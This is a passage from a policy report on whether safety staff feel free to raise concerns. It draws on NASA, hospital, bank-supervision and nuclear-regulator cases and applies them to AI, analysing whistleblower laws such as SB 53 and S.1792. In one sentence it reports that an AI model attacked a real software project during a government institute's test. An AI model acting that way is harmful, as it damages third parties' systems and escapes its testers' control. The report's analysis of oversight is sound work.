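Rocha told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the issue with his own manager and deferred to the decision. This fits one of the five beliefs that Detert and Edmondson identified, that one should not go over the boss's head, and it need not involve fear. Rocha later told the New York Times that he had lost the drive to fight because nobody was supporting him, which sounds like futility.

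When investigators asked other engineers on the team why they had not pressed their concerns harder, the engineers said that people who questioned the shuttle's safety could expect ridicule from colleagues and managers. This is a chilling effect, though the engineers feared for their standing rather than their jobs.

Schedule pressure mainly affected the managers. NASA had committed to launching a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe without the photographs that managers had decided not to obtain.

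Protection from retaliation might therefore have encouraged some of Rocha's colleagues to speak up, but Rocha needed a legitimate way to go around his managers, or the right to order the photographs without their approval. The Board thought that NASA could perhaps have attempted a rescue with another shuttle if it had discovered the damage early. But sending the email might not have saved the crew, because the managers already knew that engineers wanted pictures and had turned them down.

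### Whether hospital staff challenge a senior colleague

Accident reports depend on people's memories of why they kept quiet, but researchers in hospitals have staged errors by a senior colleague and watched how others responded.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment with 22 nurses on real hospital wards. A man each nurse had never met telephoned, said he was a doctor, and ordered twice the maximum daily dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one nurses were ready to give it when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would refuse.

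Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson suspected that the nurses had obeyed largely because they did not know the drug. In their 1977 experiment, nurses were ordered to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and were free to consult colleagues. Only two of 18 went ahead. Together, the experiments suggest that people find it much easier to resist authority when they are sure of the facts and can check with someone else, although both experiments were small and they differed from each other in several ways.

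A later experiment isolated the effect of the senior person's behaviour. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon then told all of them to do something wrong. In the encouraged group, 82% challenged the instruction, compared with 30% in the discouraged group. Because the assignment was random, the surgeon's manner almost certainly caused the difference. The students had no salary at stake, but the surgeon also threatened them with nothing worse than disapproval.

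Training has had less consistent effects, as these studies of doctors and nurses show.

| Study | Participants | How researchers judged the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) | 40 trainee anaesthetists | Behaviour in simulations before and after training | More and better challenges to senior doctors |
| Sayre and colleagues (2012) | 145 nurses | Nurses' own reports | More speaking up |
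| Raemer and colleagues (2016) | 71 qualified anaesthetists | Behaviour in a simulation, with a randomly chosen untrained group | No significant difference |

The first study had no untrained group, so the trainees may have improved only because it was their second simulation. The nurses' reports may reflect greater confidence, or a wish to give the answer the course had taught them. The third study had the strongest design and found no benefit. The anaesthetists told Raemer and colleagues that they had been held back by uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. A workshop that teaches people how to word a challenge may not change any of these.

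One trial cannot show that training never works, but Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe also found mixed results in their 2020 systematic review of 14 attempts, most of them educational, to make healthcare staff feel safer or speak up more. An employer that wants people to object would probably do better to change how senior staff respond than to train junior staff.

### What carries over to AI

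In all four industries, as in AI, a few experts may be the only people who understand a danger. Rocha's team knew enough to worry about the foam, but managers controlled the means of investigating it. Anonymity is also weak in such small groups, which is why the NRC does not publish allegation counts for most small nuclear businesses.

Schedule pressure is another close similarity between these industries and AI development. The schedule took priority at Watts Bar, as it did when OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring. Employers in both fields also control the careers of the people responsible for oversight. Boeing's delegated inspectors had legal authority from the government, but their managers could still influence their pay.

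AI companies could adopt one requirement from the NRC's 2009 order to TVA. The NRC told TVA to review disciplinary actions before taking them, and to consider how to limit any chilling effect if staff might mistake a legitimate action for retaliation. Such a review might have prompted OpenAI to reassure colleagues when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026. The order did not guarantee compliance, since TVA failed to follow it properly for almost two years.

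A nuclear operator can point to a written procedure, and an aircraft inspector to a design standard, but AI evaluators have far fewer settled standards. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much evidence is enough to rule out misalignment. An evaluator who objects often has to argue both that the result is correct and that it matters, which makes the objection easier to dismiss.

Nuclear companies need a licence to operate, and senior operators hold their own licences, so the regulator can threaten a business or a career. A licence can strengthen the position of an operator who refuses an unsafe order, but admitting a mistake may put the licence at risk. AI companies need no comparable licence to train a model, and their evaluators have no professional licence to invoke.

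No AI regulator has an established programme for interviewing a company's safety staff, department by department, about whether they are afraid to raise concerns. The NRC has one, but it may be shrinking. At Watts Bar, the team that inspected how the plant identified and resolved problems also interviewed staff about their freedom to raise concerns, according to the NRC (2017). In 2026 the commissioners told the NRC's staff to hold these inspections every three years and confine them to the companies' systems for correcting faults. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, lists a reduction from four inspectors to two and from four subjects to one. The wider overhaul will cut direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC can still investigate allegations, but it may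 be slower to notice when a plant's staff are too frightened to make them.

Drug errors in hospitals are common enough to count, so researchers can compare wards or test whether a new rule leads nurses to catch more errors. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare for this, so a company cannot judge from outcomes whether its evaluators were speaking freely. The hospital evidence applies much better to operators, such as radiologists and benefits officers, who make many decisions a day that an employer can eventually check.

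## Evidence from regulators and inspectors

A company can complain to a government examiner's managers about an unwelcome finding, though it can't dismiss the examiner. The fullest evidence of how such complaints affect examiners comes from bank supervision, because legislators and central banks investigate when a large bank fails.

### What an examiner risks by acting

An examiner who orders a bank to raise more capital may face a lawsuit from its owners. The bank's executives may also complain to the examiner's superiors, or to a politician who wants the bank to keep lending. An examiner who hopes to work in banking later may not want a reputation for being difficult.

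In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested some of these explanations. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a schedule set in advance, which let the economists compare the two groups' ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in the industry. An examiner's employer clearly affects the ratings, but concern for the local economy isn't necessarily a sign of fear.

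Examiners may also receive more blame for a visible intervention than for an omission nobody notices. If an examiner forces a bank to sell risky assets and the bank survives, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have failed. Suppose that intervening costs the examiner A in complaints and scrutiny, even when it was necessary. Doing nothing costs F, but only if the bank fails and somebody traces the failure to the examiner. If q is the chance that the bank will fail without intervention, and t is the chance that somebody then blames the examiner, intervening is safer for the examiner only if

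q · t · F > A

With invented figures in which F is ten times A, the result depends heavily on t.

| Chance that the examiner is blamed for a failure (t) | Examiner intervenes if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100%, so never |

Committees and shared responsibility reduce the personal blame an examiner can expect for a bad outcome. An examiner who was one of 15 people at a meeting can expect little blame if the bank fails two years later.

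### The Beim report

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors could learn from the financial crisis. Beim and a team from the New York Fed interviewed the institution's staff. According to ProPublica's account, republished by Common Dreams (2014), the team felt free to be blunt because the report was supposed to stay internal.

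Beim concluded that the bank's culture was too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Staff tried to reach consensus, and several layers of review could weaken a finding before it reached the supervised bank. Some interviewees thought supervisors had been too deferential to banks and had pursued problems less forcefully as a result. Others were afraid to contradict their superiors, including one who said, "Until I know what my boss thinks I don't want to tell you."

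The interviewees described both a fear of speaking up and a sense that it was futile. One had stopped raising ideas after being "shot down a couple of times". Beim recommended that managers consider, in annual appraisals, how willing employees are to speak up and to contradict them.

The commission investigating the financial crisis released the report in 2011. It is strong evidence that some examiners felt unable to speak up, since they said so to a team that included their own colleagues. However, the report doesn't show how many felt this way or which warnings they withheld. After a crisis, supervisors may also prefer to blame the culture when they simply failed to see the danger.

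Beim had also advised the New York Fed in 1997, when he recommended that examiners monitor banks continuously instead of relying on one examination at the end of the year. Continuous monitoring gives examiners more information, but they also see the same bankers every day. In 2009 one supervisor told Beim that they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job, meaning that regulators had come to share the interests of those they regulate.

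### Carmen Segarra's dismissal

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as a senior bank examiner in October 2011. Her first assignment was to examine how the investment bank Goldman Sachs managed conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance.

Segarra's account of what followed appears in the Second Circuit's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015). In March 2012 her colleagues on the legal and compliance risk team agreed that the finding should go into the annual letter to Goldman. On 15 May two officials who managed the New York Fed's relationship with Goldman allegedly tried to make her change it. The New York Fed dismissed her on 23 May and said the reason was entirely her performance.

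Segarra sued in 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the case without deciding why she had lost her job or whether Goldman had followed the guidance (*Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al*, 2014). The law she relied on protects bank examiners who provide information about a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The judge ruled that the guidance was neither, because it advised banks on what they "should" do without legally binding them. The judge also ruled that refusing to change a finding does not count as providing information.

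The ruling left a large gap in protection for examiners, who often judge whether a bank follows good practice. They may be protected when they report a broken regulation but not when they report a dangerous weakness that breaks only guidance. The law also covers reports of gross mismanagement and serious dangers to the public, but the judge found that Segarra had not plausibly alleged that she was dismissed for making such a report.

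The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in September 2015. In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of NY*, the court rejected Segarra's attempt to revise her complaint.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in September 2014. In one recording, a New York Fed official called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". The recordings support her account of a cautious culture, but they don't show whether she was a good examiner or why the New York Fed dismissed her. Her case could still discourage other examiners, who could see that she had lost her job and then her lawsuit, and that no court had heard evidence about why she was dismissed.

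### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own 2023 review show that supervisors did little to force the bank to fix its most serious weaknesses.

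| Weakness | What supervisors did | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Repeatedly noted weaknesses, but rated management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 | Reluctance or poor judgement |
| Ability to meet withdrawals | Rated it strong from 2017 to 2021, and still satisfactory after that | Mostly poor judgement |
| Exposure to interest rates | Noted deficiencies in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022 | Reluctance to escalate |

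The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had deliberated too much and kept gathering evidence in an environment that depended on consensus. It also criticised its own policies from the years after a 2018 law loosened rules for banks of this size. These policies increased the burden of proof on supervisors, which sometimes led to "a reluctance to escalate issues".

This is clear evidence that examiners held back, but weaker evidence that they did so out of fear for themselves. Supervisors may wait for more proof simply because their agency has told them to. They may also have believed that they needed solid data before speaking, as Detert and Edmondson found among corporate employees. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, shows that the 2023 review itself cited Beim's findings on risk aversion and deference.

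More direct evidence of fear comes from a September 2026 review of the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, conducted by the consultancy Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's finding that examiners considered it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) adds that staff worried about acting unless they were certain they were right.

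That finding closely matches the definition of a chilling effect, but outsiders can't check it because the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes Starling's first results as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so those results may contain little new testimony about what examiners feared.

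### Weak rules and poor judgement

The two reviews disagree about deregulation. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review concluded that looser rules and a less assertive approach had made supervision worse. Starling's September findings rejected the 2018 law as a cause of the delays and cleared Randal Quarles, who led supervision until October 2021.

Both reviews came from people with a stake in the findings. Michael Barr, who led the first, favoured stricter rules. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision who commissioned the second, had voted for the looser rules. Democratic senators objected to Starling's connections with Quarles in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Quarles had done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

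Bowman argued that Quarles left before the bank's weaknesses became most apparent. He could still have influenced examiners, because staff can keep following an approach after the official who introduced it leaves. But Beim described the same caution in New York nine years before the 2018 law. Deregulation may have made examiners more reluctant to act, but it can't have been the original cause of their caution.

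Others think the main problem was what examiners paid attention to. One witness argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had become distracted from basic financial risks and behaved more like management consultants. The 31 warnings are consistent with this, since a bank can receive dozens of warnings without anyone dealing with the most important one. The central bank's internal watchdog, the Federal Reserve OIG, published a *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which recommended guidance to make supervisors consider future risks as well as current financial results. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more of the blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises.

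In its second report, in November 2026, Starling attributed the failure to divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Supervisors had taken substantial action, but it had not solved the bank's problems. The report drew on interviews with current and former officials, and Starling plans to publish its final report in early 2027, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026).

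Poor judgement best explains the supervisors' high rating of the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, since fear would not make them think a weak bank was strong. Reluctance better explains their delay in issuing a formal finding on interest rates, since they saw the deficiency three years in a row. Protecting examiners from reprisals might have led to an earlier finding, but not to an accurate rating of the bank's ability to meet withdrawals.

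### Complaints from banks in 2026

The Federal Reserve responded to the September findings by requiring examination teams to report every month, directly to the leaders of supervision, on matters where they were unsure whether to act. This should make omissions easier to trace, which gives examiners a personal reason to intervene sooner. Examiners who want to protect themselves could also submit long lists of minor doubts.

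Other changes may have the opposite effect. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had sidelined some examiners after bank executives complained. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* (2026) summarises a letter in which senators asked Bowman about the report and wrote that removing examiners at banks' request would have a "chilling effect across the entire bank examiner workforce". According to Banking Dive, the Journal's sources also said some examiners took Bowman's policies to mean they should not be tough on banks.

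The senators were Bowman's political opponents, and their letter relied on press reports. If those reports are accurate, though, examiners have learned that they can lose an assignment because a bank complained.

Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30%. Derby reports in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* that Bowman wants examiners to concentrate on core financial risks. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026) describes plans to withdraw warnings that don't fit this priority. Fewer warnings could make the important ones harder to ignore. But an examiner whose past warnings are withdrawn while the division loses staff may decide that writing another is futile and risky.

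### Legal protection for supervisors

The Basel Core Principles are minimum standards for bank supervision, written by an international committee of central banks and supervisors. Principle 2 requires legal protection for supervisors and their staff against lawsuits over what they do, or fail to do, while carrying out their duties in good faith. The law should also protect them from the cost of defending themselves.

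The cost of a defence matters because immunity doesn't prevent every lawsuit. British law protected the Bank of England from claims of ordinary negligence when the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991. BCCI's liquidators, who were recovering money for its creditors, therefore sued the Bank of England for acting in bad faith. They abandoned the case in 2005, after 12 years. An examiner facing such a case without an employer's financial support could be ruined before winning.

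The protection covers omissions as well as actions, so it reduces officials' personal legal risk from both. It should still encourage intervention, because a bank's owners know exactly who closed it and have the money to sue, while the victims of inaction often don't know which official to blame. But immunity for omissions also removes one penalty for examiners who neglect their work.

There is little evidence that legal protection changes enforcement. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2011), by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, examined more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. It found no robust relationship between how close banks were to insolvency and their country's compliance with the principles, which include legal protection for supervisors. But the study did not isolate legal protection from the other requirements, and it measured the condition of banks, not how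 often supervisors acted. Countries with strong legal protection also tend to differ in other ways, such as having better courts. The case for protecting examiners from lawsuits is sensible, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on proof that protection makes examiners bolder.

### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The NRC, which polices chilled workplaces at nuclear plants, has formal procedures for its own staff to disagree with it. According to an NRC history, the differing professional opinion process began around 1976, apparently after some employees made technical concerns public. The NRC's *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions* stated that the agency would judge each opinion on its merits and pursue it to a resolution.

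Employees have two formal routes. Someone reviewing a draft document can refuse to endorse it and explain why, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. Managers must respond, but they can still issue the document. An employee who disagrees with an established decision or policy can submit a differing professional opinion. The case then moves through these steps:

1. The employee submits a written statement, and a programme manager checks that it qualifies.
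2. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats.
3. The panel studies the evidence, interviews the employee and reports its conclusions.
4. The senior manager decides what to do.
5. The employee can appeal to a higher official, usually the NRC's executive director for operations.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013 to argue that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and then his appeal in 2014. His case shows that an inspector can get a detailed answer to a serious objection, though it does not show whether the answer was right.

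The NRC does not appear to publish a reliable figure for how often these opinions change a decision. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because a panel may reject an employee's main claim but recommend clearer guidance, and managers may correct an error informally before anyone submits an opinion.

Staff surveys give a better idea of how risky employees think it is to speak up. *Fission Stories #194*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, reports that nearly a fifth of the NRC's workforce expected negative consequences from using the process. Only 61% thought that employees could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, though some of the other 39% may have been unsure rather than afraid.

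The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that the share of staff who said fear of reprisal kept them from disclosing a suspected violation of law rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. In another survey, 53% said their colleagues would not use the non-concurrence process to raise a safety concern. That question asked people to guess about others, so the answers are better evidence of the process's reputation than of how staff would behave.

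Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees who used the agency's dissent procedures described a backlash, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). NRC staff acknowledged in an internal report that the perception of negative consequences could discourage people from raising concerns, even if none had occurred.

In January 2018 Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years, completed a 100-page internal NRC study of reprisal. According to Utility Dive, it used 2013 and 2016 surveys of staff who had submitted differing opinions. People whose opinions the NRC had rejected may have been more inclined to see a poor appraisal as punishment, but they also knew far more about the process than colleagues who had never used it. Lochbaum (2018) argued in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled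 Work Environment* that the study showed the agency had a chilled workplace.

The cover memo released for *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (Pedersen, 2018) shows that the NRC at first withheld the whole study from the public. The NRC later released a version without some survey answers, saying they could invade the privacy of employees who had dissented. That is a reasonable concern when only a few people have used a procedure, but the omissions made the study harder for outsiders to assess. By 2019 the NRC was considering new ways for staff to report retaliation and planned to ask all employees whether they had experienced it.

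### Job security at government AI bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office are much younger than the NRC or the Federal Reserve. Of the three, CAISI has had the most visible political disruption. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. The same month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff, which worried the institute's employees because most of them had been hired in the past year. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and narrowed its focus.

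CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it could lose access as well as political support if it published a critical report. It has published harsh findings, including a September 2025 report that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less secure than American ones. Anyone could download those models, and the administration regarded China as a rival, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI's staff would feel equally free to criticise an American company.

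The UK institute also depends largely on voluntary access. It belongs to a government department, and ministers can change its priorities without passing a law. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in at least one case the institute published a finding that embarrassed both itself and a company whose cooperation it needs. It reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test the institute ran in July 2026.

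The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill because the AI Act gives the Commission powers over them. The Act scheduled the power to fine developers of general-purpose models to start in August 2026. But the office recruited many of its first technical specialists as contract agents, who have less job security than permanent EU officials. Its staff also work on rules that the US government has criticised, and their political superiors may want to avoid a trade dispute.

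There appears to be no public evidence that an examiner at any of these three bodies softened or withheld a finding out of fear. Leadership changes and temporary contracts give staff reasons to be cautious, but they don't show how staff have behaved. None of the three seems to have published a survey like the NRC's, in which employees could say whether they felt safe disagreeing with their agency.

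## What the law protects and what it leaves out

Carmen Segarra lost her case against the New York Fed because the guidance she accused Goldman of neglecting was not a "law or regulation". People who report dangers in AI systems could lose for a similar reason. Whistleblowers are people who report wrongdoing or danger where they work, and American law protects them mostly one industry at a time. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that federal laws protect staff in aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but that no equivalent covers AI.

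AI staff can try to use laws written for other purposes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, so an employee could argue that a company misled investors by breaking its public promises about safety. That argument would not work if the company had made no such promises, even if its model was dangerous.

### How a retaliation claim works

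The details differ from law to law, but a court deciding a retaliation claim generally asks five questions:

1. Does the law cover this worker? Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, volunteers or former staff.
2. Does it cover what the worker reported? Many laws require a suspected violation of the law. Broader ones include serious dangers that break no law.
3. Did the worker tell someone the law recognises, such as a manager, a regulator or a legislator?
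4. Did the worker reasonably believe the report? A worker who was wrong can still win if the belief was reasonable.
5. Did the report lead to the punishment?

A worker whose case fails on any of these points usually loses.

Whistleblowers often find it hardest to prove that the employer punished them because of their warning, since the employer holds most of the evidence and may have had several reasons for acting. Suppose an engineer warns a regulator about a model in March and forwards a confidential file to a friend in April, and the company dismisses the engineer in May. In an ordinary employment case, the engineer may have to prove that the company would not have dismissed them without the warning.

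Congress wrote an easier rule for aviation workers. The engineer only has to show that the warning was probably a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer for the file alone. It might show, for example, that it had dismissed other people for forwarding similar files. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same rule, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that workers suing under it don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. A rule like this would suit disputes such as the one over Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI had punished a minor leak so harshly because of a memo about security.

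A worker who wins can usually get lost pay and legal costs, and sometimes the job back. Some laws also fine the employer.

### A contractor who tells an outside evaluator

Suppose an AI company hires a freelance red-teamer, who discovers that a new model can guide an unskilled person through an attack on a hospital's computers. The company plans to release the model anyway, and neither the law nor the company's published safety policy clearly forbids this. The red-teamer describes the problem to an outside evaluator such as METR, and the company ends the red-teamer's contract.

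| Law | Status in December 2026 | Covers the contractor? | Covers this danger? | Covers a report to an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No, because a human would direct the attack | No |
| Section 740 of New York's Labor Law | In force | Yes | Yes, if it is "substantial and specific" | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes | Only if the company may have breached the AI Act | Rarely |
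| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) | Not passed | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably not |

The red-teamer would probably lose under all four. Reporting the same finding to a manager or a government agency would give the red-teamer a reasonable claim under New York's law or S.1792, and perhaps under the EU directive.

Lawmakers have a reason to limit who can receive a report, since a company can more easily trust a regulator with its secrets than whomever an employee chooses. But an evaluator may be the only outsider with the expertise to tell whether the red-teamer is right. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations, and none of these laws would clearly protect such contact.

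### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 by a working group that California's governor had requested, recommended both whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside testers. SB 53, which the governor signed that September, contains whistleblower protections but no safe harbour. The law applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

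SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of its rules, which require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who learns that the company skipped a test its framework promised can therefore report a violation of the law rather than just a broken promise. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI considers this wider range of reportable problems the law's main success.

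The protection is much narrower for dangers that break no rule. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report them, and it is unclear how many people that includes. A court might read that phrase to cover only the safety team, or to include engineers who protect the model from theft.

The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A model whose bad medical advice killed hundreds of people one at a time would meet neither requirement.

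California had reasons to set a high threshold, since SB 53 is about catastrophes and staff who specialise in them are likely to make better-informed reports. But a researcher with one strange test result can't calculate whether an eventual accident would hurt 40 people or 60. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will itself have a chilling effect, much as Schauer's theory of vague rules predicts.

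California legislators removed protections for contractors while amending the bill, according to a legislative analysis, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Excluding contractors leaves a gap in the law's coverage because AI companies often hire them for red teaming and safety tests.

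SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by using a version of the contributing-factor rule, and it lets a court order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But the state can fine an employer only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although a successful lawsuit could cost the company much more.

Covered employees may use the company's anonymous reporting channel if they believe their report "in good faith", but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe it. An employee who honestly reported a weak suspicion could therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished them.

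### New York's law and the EU directive

New York's main whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, covers more of the red-teamer's situation than SB 53 does, although it was not written with AI in mind. It has protected independent contractors since 2022, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, has no whistleblower section, so AI workers in the state rely on Section 740.

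Under New York's Section 740, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before contacting a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. A worker who wins can get reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages. But Section 740 lacks the contributing-factor rule, so workers may have more to prove than under SB 53.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees as well as contractors, volunteers, shareholders and people who work for a company's subcontractors. It also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer because of a report. That could matter in AI, where couples and close friends often work for the same few companies. If a worker shows that they suffered harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that it had good grounds for its action.

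The AI Act extended the directive to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. Reporting a danger is protected only if the person also suspects a breach, but the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the company in the example had done little about the hospital attacks, the red-teamer might reasonably suspect a breach of that duty. Telling an evaluator would still be protected only in unusual cases, for instance if the company had appointed that evaluator to run its internal reporting channel.

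The directive protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law, so a worker's prospects also depend on national courts.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced S.1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else at the employer who seems to have authority to investigate.

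A lawyer might argue that a hired evaluator belongs to that last group. METR's evaluators would fit it poorly, since they answer to METR, which takes no fee from developers.

S.1792 uses the aviation law's contributing-factor rule. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs.

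In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but criticise the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They say no other federal whistleblower law uses this wording, and that workers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. In the example, the company could argue that it had responded by adding a warning label to the model. Courts might take years to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and until then no lawyer could confidently tell the red-teamer whether a report would be protected.

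The bill also leaves out most staff of outside evaluators. A METR researcher, for example, works for METR, not for the developer being evaluated. If the researcher found evidence that the developer had misled a regulator, the developer could end METR's access without breaking the law. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

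Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar problem. According to two senators who had helped write it, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in S.1792 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described this as the proposal's best chance of a vote. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*,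 2026). Congress was still working on it in October, when the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to add limits on military AI. Neither S.1792 nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

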